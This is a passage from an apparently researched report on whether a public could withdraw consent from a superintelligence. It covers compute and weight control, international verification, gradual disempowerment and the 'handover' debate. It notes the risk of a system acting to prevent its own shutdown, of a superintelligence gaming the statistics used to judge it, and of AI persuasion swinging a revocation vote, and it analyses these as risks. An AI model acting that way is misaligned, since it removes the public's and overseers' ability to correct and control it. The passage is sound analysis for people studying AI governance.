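| Dangerous models | Someone develops one | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone releases one | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI and supports it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Reversible |
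| Politics | Countries refuse international verification | Reversible |
| Politics | Countries won't enforce the rules | Reversible |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, but they follow a sensible pattern. Everything Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse is information, either a better method or a finished model. Most of what he considers reversible is a human decision, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors.

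The pathways also lead to one another. In Barnett's analysis, eight of the other fourteen could directly cause someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model, the event he most wants to prevent. A public that authorized superintelligence would be choosing that event. If he is right, the vote would largely remove the option to restrain AI later, even if everything went well for years afterwards.

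However, a public doesn't have to eliminate a model to stop people from using it, and stopping its use is more achievable.

### Switching off the machines

Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a single cluster of only a few chips can then run it. This is why he wants governments to control training. A building with 100,000 chips is harder to hide than a few chips that would fit in an office.

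A few chips can serve only a few users. If hospitals, banks and government departments all relied on a superintelligence, its operator would probably run it in large data centers, which the police could enter and the electricity company could disconnect. A government could therefore end most use of the system fairly quickly, even if a hidden copy survived somewhere.

A few chips might also run a superintelligence too slowly to be of much use. Today's "reasoning" models do better when they compute for longer, and Barnett accepts that if dangerous abilities needed a lot of computing, perhaps only large clusters could supply it. This protection would probably weaken over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone make models about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a system that needed 10,000 chips to run at launch would need about 1,100 two years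 later.

Barnett reports that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, which makes the machines easier to find. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for advanced memory and for the machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so Barnett doesn't expect this concentration to change soon. He thinks governments could track new chips considerably more easily than those already sold. Tracking new chips should help more over time, because old chips fail or become outdated, and anyone with a hidden stock would need replacements.

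But even a small untracked share could be a problem. If the world had ten million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for the largest training run in Barnett's range. He mentions smuggling, military data centers, and governments that might stockpile chips because they expect a ban.

Governments can still restrict computing power, including what companies are already using. A US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to data centers, anywhere in the world, that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not AI that outperforms all humans.

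According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies to remote GPU access above the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model. Data centers that were already selling this much access have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat could work on a foreign company without a raid on its premises, because the company will want to buy the next generation of chips.

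Before the new rule, US controls covered chips shipped to China but not the computing that Chinese companies rented elsewhere. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) also reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The new rule is only weeks old, so nobody knows yet how well it will work. It also formally abolished an export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the government had never enforced. Controlling chips may be more practical, but it doesn't recall model weights that have already left the country.

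### Recalling every copy

Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Some models are already larger. According to Tunguz (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the file. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes. A superintelligence might be far bigger, but even a 100-terabyte file would fit on a shelf of hard drives.

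Many copies of a model exist before anybody decides whether to deploy it. During an ordinary training run, developers hold the weights on many chips at once and save snapshots. By the time a public voted to withdraw its consent, the operator might also have copied the finished model to data centers on several continents.

If the government ordered the operator to delete every copy of the weights and the operator did so, it could show inspectors the erased disks but couldn't prove that no other copies existed. Keeping a tamper-proof record of every copy from the start of training would help, but Barnett notes that someone might still extract the weights, and that the developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

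A model becomes harder to recall as more people gain access to its weights. If one company has kept the weights to itself, the authorities at least know whom to search and question. If the company has shared them with a small group of partners, the authorities might prevent further spread but could hardly confirm that they had succeeded. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights from a public website, Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people from running the model, provided it is small enough to run on chips that nobody monitors. An authorization that allowed publication would therefore give up far more of the ability to recall the model than one that required the operator to guard the weights. A system that acted to prevent its own shutdown would be even harder to recall.

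How much a surviving copy matters depends on why the public changed its mind. If people object to the way a superintelligence runs schools and tax offices, closing the large data centers would give them nearly everything they want, and a privately kept copy would do little harm. If they have learned that the system could help a small group kill millions of people, even one copy might be too dangerous. Barnett has catastrophes in mind, so his conclusion is probably too pessimistic for a public that only objects to being governed this way.

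### Training a replacement

The public would also have to prevent anyone from training a new system, which gets harder as methods improve. If training takes 50,000 chips today and becomes *g* times as efficient each year, it will take 50,000 / *g*^*t* chips after *t* years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after two years | Chips needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12,500 | 1,563 |
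| 3-fold | 5,556 | 206 |
| 10-fold | 500 | Fewer than 1 |
| 60-fold | 14 | Fewer than 1 |

If the chips were H100s and efficiency tripled each year, the training run would fall below the new US threshold within four years. If efficiency rose 60-fold each year, it would take about one year. A legal limit on computing would therefore have to be lowered repeatedly, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

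Barnett gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold for the yearly gain, and the top of that range comes from his own institute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The yearly gain is 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how the author combines the trends. For the following year, the author expects only about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

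*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a lower estimate. Its best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold, though the author says this might change from day to day. Researchers often don't know how much computing power a company used, and they have to fit trends to a few models.

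Small groups may also benefit less than the table suggests because, according to Epoch AI, some improvements help more as the amount of computing grows. In one experiment, replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at a very small scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. Someone with 200 chips may therefore gain much less from new methods than a company with 50,000.

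Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a rough correction for this. With computing fixed at one very small amount, efficiency doubled about every 13 months rather than every eight. At the slower rate, training would still need about 2,000 chips after five years, rather than 206. Almost all of that progress came from the switch to transformers, so later gains at this scale may have been much smaller.

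Some of the measured progress also comes from training new models on the output of stronger ones. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from while using 3% of the computing. If a government shut down the strongest systems, latecomers could no longer get new training data from them, though they could still use any output they had saved.

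We can roughly check these estimates against how quickly open-weight models, which people can download, catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026, but its *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public tests.

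If a similar lag held for superintelligence, the public would have between four and ten months before anyone could download a comparable system, which is hardly enough time to notice a problem, campaign about it and hold a vote. But the lag is this short because well-funded companies are free to train large models and publish them. A law that stopped them could make it much longer, at least in the countries where it applied.

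### Could people forget how to build it?

Barnett considers better methods almost impossible to reverse, on the natural assumption that people can't unlearn them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned that assumption for nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*.

MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish two kinds of knowledge, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. People can write down explicit knowledge, so they can store it and pass it on "by impersonal means", such as documents or computer files. Nobody has put tacit knowledge into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people have to learn it through practice or from someone who already has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing a bomb requires both. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, much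 of their skill would be lost when they died, and a country that wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it.

According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

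People in arms control have taken seriously the idea that a technology could be forgotten. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes the analyst Ford, who warns that a country that gave up its nuclear weapons might find it "terribly hard to re-learn" how to make them after a long absence. Ford contrasts this with the writer Jonathan Schell's view that nobody can erase the knowledge from the world. Both could be right, since the physics would still be in textbooks after the engineers retired. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats disarmament as the gradual "unmaking" of a system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for.

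Part of this applies to AI. Training a leading model takes practical judgment that published papers don't fully convey, and Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the field. He suggests that governments could track these researchers and interview them regularly about their work. A secret program might struggle to recruit them without someone noticing they had disappeared.

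The comparison fails for the weights. A bomb doesn't contain instructions for making another, whereas anybody can copy a trained model without the skill its developers needed to make it. A surviving copy of a superintelligence could also do AI research, so it could teach people what they had forgotten or make their help unnecessary. Barnett writes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is therefore strongest before anyone has built superintelligence, or if inspectors had somehow found every copy.

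Forgetting is also slow, because a generation of experts has to retire first. It could help a shutdown last, but at first it would do nothing for a public that wanted the systems off this year. Letting the knowledge fade would make it harder for the public to reverse its refusal later.

### If other countries keep going

If voters in one country shut down their superintelligence while a rival country kept its systems running, they would lose the new medicines and whatever income the technology brought in. They would still face much of the risk, because a catastrophe caused by the rival's systems might cross the border.

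Voters might also be worse off militarily, so many would probably hesitate to vote for a shutdown unless the rival country stopped too. As in Landemore and Tang's stag hunt, each country would need proof that the other was holding back.

An agreement that limited only training would require inspectors to locate existing chips, confirm that large clusters were doing only what the agreement allowed, and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would also have to look for secret research programs. Even an honest country would face these inspections, because it would have to prove that its military bases held no hidden data centers. Barnett thinks satellite pictures, electricity use and sales records could provide some of the evidence without anyone entering a sensitive site.

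To stop people from running an existing superintelligence, inspectors would have to extend all this to every cluster big enough to run it, and a few chips might be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Its methods include repeating part of a computation to check what a chip was doing. The framework is designed for large-scale development and deployment, so it would be much better suited to verifying a halt to training than to finding small hidden copies.

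Another method would use a sealed area on a chip to calculate a short fingerprint of the model weights running on that chip. Inspectors could then confirm that a data center was using a model they had approved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this is one to four years away and describes the technology as nearly ready for production. Companies could report their own test results within a year, but according to the same paper, these would give very little confidence on their own. Fingerprints would be a real improvement, but they wouldn't help inspectors detect a copy running on a chip they haven't found.

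A cruder method wouldn't need new technology. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the power was off. This would be convincing for the chips that inspectors knew about. It would also shut down ordinary AI on those chips, including systems that nobody objected to, so a public might have to give up far more than superintelligence to convince a rival that the superintelligence was off.

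Barnett's most hopeful precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Inspectors can count missiles and could count chips in much the same way, but they can't count copies of a file. The precedent is therefore better evidence for a treaty that controls hardware than for one that promises deletion.

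An agreement is easier to reach while the United States and China lead in AI, as they currently do, because each could bring in its allies. If AI development spread more widely, more governments would have to agree, and a war between the two countries would probably end the talks. Barnett also thinks an agreement would need credible punishments, possibly including military force in extreme cases. Committing to these would be hard for a government whose voters only recently approved the technology.

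### What would have to be in place before launch

Most of Barnett's recommendations are steps governments should take early. He wants them to find existing chips and to require new chips to report their location securely to work. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large data centers instead, and keep the number of chipmakers small. He describes these measures as relatively cheap and says they don't amount to a halt.

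A public that wanted the option of withdrawing its consent could write similar conditions into the system's licence. The licence could name the data centers allowed to hold the weights, forbid publishing them, and require a shutdown rehearsal before the system went into general use. These conditions would leave far fewer places to search for copies, though they wouldn't prove that no others existed. They would have to be set before the weights were released, because nobody can add them to weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

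Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would make it too late for restraint to work, and that there is no reliable way to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. He concludes that governments should act before the evidence is clear. Someone less worried about AI could object that this reasoning would justify almost any precaution. The objection has some force against a permanent ban, but much less against keeping a list of where the chips are.

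The same conditions would concentrate power. If only four data centers could run a superintelligence, inspectors would have an easier job, but so would anyone who wanted to control the system and keep it running against the public's wishes.

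## Political analyses and experiments on whether the public would keep the power to revoke

A public that votes to stop a superintelligence needs somebody to carry out the decision. Governments and companies usually obey laws they dislike, partly out of habit and conviction and partly because citizens can penalize them for disobeying. If superintelligence did most of the work in a society, citizens might lose the ability to impose those penalties while keeping all their legal rights.

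### Why governments listen

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without an AI rebellion or any single great advance in AI. States and economies serve people tolerably well partly because they can't run without them. A government needs workers to tax, clerks to administer its laws and soldiers who will follow orders. If AI gradually replaced these people, the government would have less reason to care what they thought. Competition would make this hard to resist, since a country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind one that didn't.

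Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments that depend on income from oil or minerals to neglect their citizens, whose health and education add little to that income. Drago and Laine worry that a government or company that depended on income from AI would have the same incentives.

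This could affect a vote to revoke. Suppose, for example, that the people who control a superintelligence would gain 20 by ignoring the vote. If the citizens' work, taxes and compliance are worth 60 to them, the citizens can make them obey by threatening to withhold all three. If AI has reduced that value to 10, the threat fails, because the people in control would still be 10 better off even if every citizen carried it out.

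Not everyone would join a strike. If each citizen's cooperation is worth the same amount, a strike needs a larger share of citizens to succeed as the total value of their cooperation falls.

| Value of all citizens' cooperation | Share who must withhold it |
|---|---|
| 60 | More than 33% |
| 40 | More than 50% |
| 25 | More than 80% |
| 10 | Even 100% is not enough |

The gain from ignoring the vote could grow at the same time. If the system became valuable enough to raise that gain from 20 to 50, and citizens' cooperation was still worth 60, more than 83% of the public would have to join in. Citizens would also risk more by joining in if they depended on the system for income or medical care.

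Citizens can have political influence without economic power of their own. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Their votes count because judges, police officers and soldiers would probably turn against a government that ignored an election. But AI could replace those people as well as other workers.

Wealth that doesn't come from citizens' work hasn't always corrupted governments. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. This is some evidence that institutions can survive such wealth if they are strong before it arrives. The example is less reassuring about AI, because AI could also do the work of civil servants, which oil could not.

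*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. This is a big assumption, because millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for some time and could use them to tax the technology, slow it down or ban it. But they might not do so early enough. A public whose cooperation had fallen in value from 60 to 25 could still win, but people might not be able to tell from daily life that they were running out of time.

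Both arguments are about incentives, and no democracy has yet replaced most of its workers and officials with AI. They give us reason to expect that the public's power to revoke consent would weaken, but they don't show how fast or whether it would disappear.

### A superintelligence with a revocable charter

The authorization for a superintelligence could include a right to revoke it. Rost analyzes a system whose charter includes such a right. In Rost's example, the system governs only a defined area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions may suspend, replace or dissolve it, and they must reauthorize it at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job.

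He applies six tests, each of which he first tries out on an institution that exists or has existed.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's comparison | What might fix a superintelligence's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Software that scores criminal defendants | New political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone impose penalties? | Central banks | Technical progress |
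| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power, even if it behaves well? | The European Commission | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Can society cope if it fails or has to go? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better institutions |

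Delegation normally works because the people who delegate can monitor the delegate, as legislators do with a central bank. Most citizens couldn't set an interest rate, but legislators with a few economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor, and appoint someone else when the term ends. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still track inflation and replace the governor at the end of the term.

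Rost argues that these checks would fail together under a superintelligence because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance for themselves. Legislators who can't judge the system's work can't tell a good explanation from a bad one or know when a penalty is due. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of three checks misses a serious abuse 20% of the time. All three would miss it only 0.8% of the time if they failed independently, but 20% of the time if they always failed together, in which case the second and third checks would add nothing.

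The Roman dictators show how people can give someone great power and get it back. The Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the system's success partly to the dictator's place in Roman society, since a man who refused to step down would have faced his neighbours and their soldiers. By contrast, the emergency powers of twentieth-century governments tended to expand and persist.

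A superintelligence might accept shutdown because it agreed that it should, or because its design made resistance impossible. Nobody has shown how to guarantee either in a system that capable. Rost adds that a system might conclude that it should accept correction because it needed people's trust to govern well, but a public could hardly rely on that when drafting a licence.

Rost is more optimistic about keeping the system within its mandate. He identifies three ways the mandate might grow. Legislatures could voluntarily hand over more tasks after seeing good results, which constitutional limits would help to control. A crisis could push the system past its limits and lead people to approve afterwards, and emergency plans made in advance would help with this. If nobody could say exactly where the system's responsibilities ended, it would help to have an independent body rule on disputes.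 Several superintelligent systems that checked one another might also be safer than a single system whose failure would cause everything else to fail.

In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected to a proposed law on collective action, the first time enough had objected to force a review. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but it was free to keep it and said it was responding to a lack of support among governments. A review body for superintelligence would need the power to issue binding orders, which the parliaments lacked.

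Voluntary expansion of the system's mandate is the hardest case for anyone who cares about consent. A legislature might give the system control of traffic, then hospital scheduling, then the budget, voting properly each time. Every step would be democratic and perhaps sensible, but the public could still end up unable to revoke the whole arrangement.

### Reasoning that is hidden and reasoning nobody could follow

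Two of the failures Rost describes have no institutional fix, and one of them depends on why people can't assess the system's reasons. The reasons may be hidden, which Rost calls opacity, or beyond human understanding even when fully disclosed, which he calls incomprehensibility.

He illustrates hidden reasoning with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it in sentencing, provided that they received warnings about its limits. Nobody outside the company that developed COMPAS could examine how it reached its scores, because the company claimed trade secret protection. But COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and a statistician could understand it if the company disclosed how it works. Engineers may eventually be able to examine an AI's reasoning in a comparable way.

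That wouldn't help with reasoning that no human mind could follow. Rost contrasts such reasoning with a judge's 200-page opinion, which is tedious, but a diligent reader can understand it because the judge and the reader think in the same general way. He expects a governing superintelligence to be incomprehensible, since its advantage would come from thinking in ways people can't.

This seems too quick, because people can often check an answer they could never have found, as mathematicians do with proofs. A superintelligence might be able to give a short, honest explanation of a plan that took it a great deal of thought to devise. Rost accepts that his verdict on legitimacy would change if the problem turned out to be only opacity. But political decisions are harder to check than proofs. If a system raises a tax and unemployment falls, someone still has to work out what would have happened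 without the increase.

An alternative is to judge the system by its results, which works for central banks and which Rost considers the most promising route to legitimacy. However, a superintelligence could predict which statistics people would use to judge it and act to improve them. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measured what people cared about.

If Dougherty is right that withdrawing consent requires no reason, a public doesn't need to understand a system to withdraw consent from it. But voters who didn't understand the system would find it difficult to use that right well. They might shut down a system that was saving their lives or keep one that was quietly harming them.

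One objection is that Rost's result was inevitable, because he applied tests from democratic theory to something more capable than any voter. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so the tests aren't rigged. That is a fair answer, but the standard is very strict. Rost treats failing any one test as enough to reject a proposal, while admitting that no actual institution passes all six perfectly. That the checks don't work independently is a stronger reason for concern than the number of tests failed.

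### Would later voters judge for themselves?

Even if those in control would obey a vote, the superintelligence might influence how people voted. Experiments have measured how much today's much weaker AI can change political opinions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale. The researchers told each model which side to argue for and compared the results with a control group that had no such conversation.

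The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted people's views by nearly 12 points. The larger GPT-4.5 shifted them by 10.5 points and xAI's Grok-3 by 9. GPT-4.5 was about 50% more persuasive in conversation than when people only read a 200-word message it had written.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing makes a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training aimed at persuasion could add more. They built a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most, then had the AI use that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

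The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which led one model to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a problem for a second vote, which is supposed to let people change their minds in response to evidence.

A ten-point shift on an opinion scale can change the vote by more or less than ten percentage points, depending on how opinions are spread and how many voters shift. Suppose 55% of the public wants to revoke a licence, and opinions form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points. If every voter had one conversation that moved them 10 points towards keeping the system, support for revocation would fall to about 42%. If only a third of voters had that conversation, revocation would still pass, with about 51%.

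A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. In the same example, a remaining shift of 4 points would leave support for revocation just under 50%, so even the faded effect could decide a close vote. An operator could also persuade people the day before the vote, leaving little time for the effect to fade.

Early AI systems were about as persuasive as ordinary people and lost to professional debaters. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts. A campaign to revoke a licence therefore couldn't assume that its best advocates would match the operator's chatbot, at least in writing.

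We can't infer from these experiments what a public would believe after living with superintelligence for ten years. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of one conversation and followed up with participants once. People would talk to a deployed system every day, which might greatly increase its influence or teach them to distrust it. They would also hear from the system's opponents, who could use AI of their own. Someone who has lost her job to the system may also be harder to persuade than a paid participant discussing an issue that a researcher picked.

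In a vote on a superintelligence's licence, the operator would have the most to lose and would also control the most persuasive speaker. That makes the vote more troubling than ordinary persuasion by politicians and newspapers, which we don't usually say takes away their audiences' power to choose. A law could forbid the system from discussing the vote, as some countries ban campaigning on election day, but it would be much harder to stop the system from influencing people's general view of whether life was going well.

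### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people who work on AI doubt that humans should keep control indefinitely. That view became the subject of a public argument in November 2026.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes "handover", in which humanity survives but a godlike AI directs its future. An employee of a leading AI company told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that he was more afraid that everyone might die. The writer Scott Alexander, whose essay Teslo quotes, defends a version of handover. He would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

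Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. A referendum would answer only part of her question. A public that could cancel the handover whenever it liked would still be in charge, so a real handover requires irrevocable consent. Giving that consent would also be a clear example of the kind of decision that van den Bergh thought a democracy may refuse to make.

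It isn't clear how many people want a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, but this is one observer's impression. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, urged a Harvard audience to reject what he calls the "silent consensus" that AI will take over the running of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If so, they may be making the same self-fulfilling mistake as the voters in Moldovanu and Rosar's model.

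An Axios report, Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), brought the argument to a wider audience on 25 November. People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and often should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning resembles the common argument that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

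Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had said society would want to hand life-critical decisions to AI, but he had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

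Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In a second Axios report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

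*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his previous remarks. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, while Williams thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

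Whether the public could revoke its consent depends less on Amodei's private beliefs than on whether his line between governing and doing tasks would hold. Driving a car is plainly a task, but deciding which patients get a transplant or which families get housing is also an act of government for the people affected. A society could automate thousands of such jobs without deciding to hand over power, which is how Rost expects a mandate to grow. A practical way to draw the line would be to ask whether people could take each job back within, say, a year. To do so, they would need to keep enough staff trained in the work.

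The journalist Garrison Lovely objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such a technology at all. He quotes a September interview in which Amodei supported some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments but said it would be "the work of years". Amodei has also written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year.

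Lovely is right that if oversight takes years and the technology takes one, the public will be asked to supervise something it never authorized. His claim that no public would vote for the technology is weaker, because about a third of Americans in Bryson Gillette's poll would allow superhuman AI once somebody had confirmed that people could control it.

Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no good alternative to handover. The only less bad option he knows of is not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, whose post he discusses, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Mowshowitz notes that this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set the limit.

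### Why the public might keep its power

Governments still have courts, police and armies, and no AI company has anything comparable. If a court ordered a company to stop running its superintelligence and the company refused, officers could arrest its executives, banks could freeze its accounts, and the electricity company could cut its power. Most employees would probably comply long before that. A determined government would be in a strong position against a private operator unless the system resisted or copies of it had already spread.

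Citizens would be in a weaker position if the government operated the system, or depended on it for revenue and for fighting wars, because they would have to rely on the government to enforce a judgment against itself. Democracies do manage this, since officials generally obey courts even when a ruling hurts the government. But citizens would most need the government to depend on their work and compliance in that situation.

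People can delegate a great deal to AI without permanently losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilization and any realistic way of getting it back. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how each of these would fail. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism for disempowerment, but nobody has shown that it would make all three fail.

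AI could also strengthen the public. A campaign for revocation might use it to read thousands of pages of operating records, draft lawsuits and organize volunteers, all of which used to require money. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) describe tools that help large groups find out what they agree on. Programs such as Pol.is collect participants' statements, let them vote on one another's, and identify those that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. Language models can now also summarize thousands of free-form answers and prompt people to reflect on their views. A tool like this could reveal that supporters and opponents of a superintelligence shared a worry about it.

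But Revel and Pénigaud think that such tools should never make binding decisions. They argue that a public has no single will for a machine to find, because how people are asked helps shape what they want. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one voter and works out who should run the country. If a superintelligence announced that it had modelled every citizen and that 58% wanted it to continue, it might be right, but the public would have lost the chance to decide differently from what it predicted.

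The best protection would be a system that obeyed lawful authority rather than its operator when the two conflict. In the earlier example, those in control gained 20 by ignoring the vote because the system kept working for them. If it stopped working for them when a court confirmed the result, they would gain nothing, and the vote would take effect even if citizens' cooperation was worth only 10. The public's economic power would then matter much less.

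Such a system would need to determine whose orders to follow. In a constitutional crisis, two governments might each claim to have won the election, and a system that chose between them would be deciding who ruled the country. Its designers could partly avoid this by naming one court and having the system stop on that court's signed order. The operator could still try to retrain the system to ignore the court, so inspectors would have to check regularly that the running version was the one the public had approved. They would need the right to inspect from the first day, because an operator that intended to ignore a vote would be unlikely to let them in later.

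## What has happened when deployed AI systems were withdrawn

Since 2023, privacy regulators, an AI company and the US government have each withdrawn an AI system that people were already using. These cases provide some evidence of how people get around a withdrawal, how hard they fight it, and how long it takes to replace a system they rely on. However, none of the systems was close to superintelligence, and no public voted on any of the withdrawals.

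### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched four months earlier. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It lifted the block on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the sudden announcement to measure what programmers lost. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured the change in output in Italy after the block and subtracted the change in Austria and France over the same days, which removes anything that affected all three countries equally.

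They found that Italian output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. However, this figure counts only "releases" (finished versions of a program that other people can install) by programmers who listed an employer or other organization. About 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a typical day, and the block cut that by about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity didn't change significantly.

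Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 users and found no overall drop. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The clearest loss was in routine work, where the share of Italian users who closed an "issue", such as a bug report, on a given day fell by about a third.

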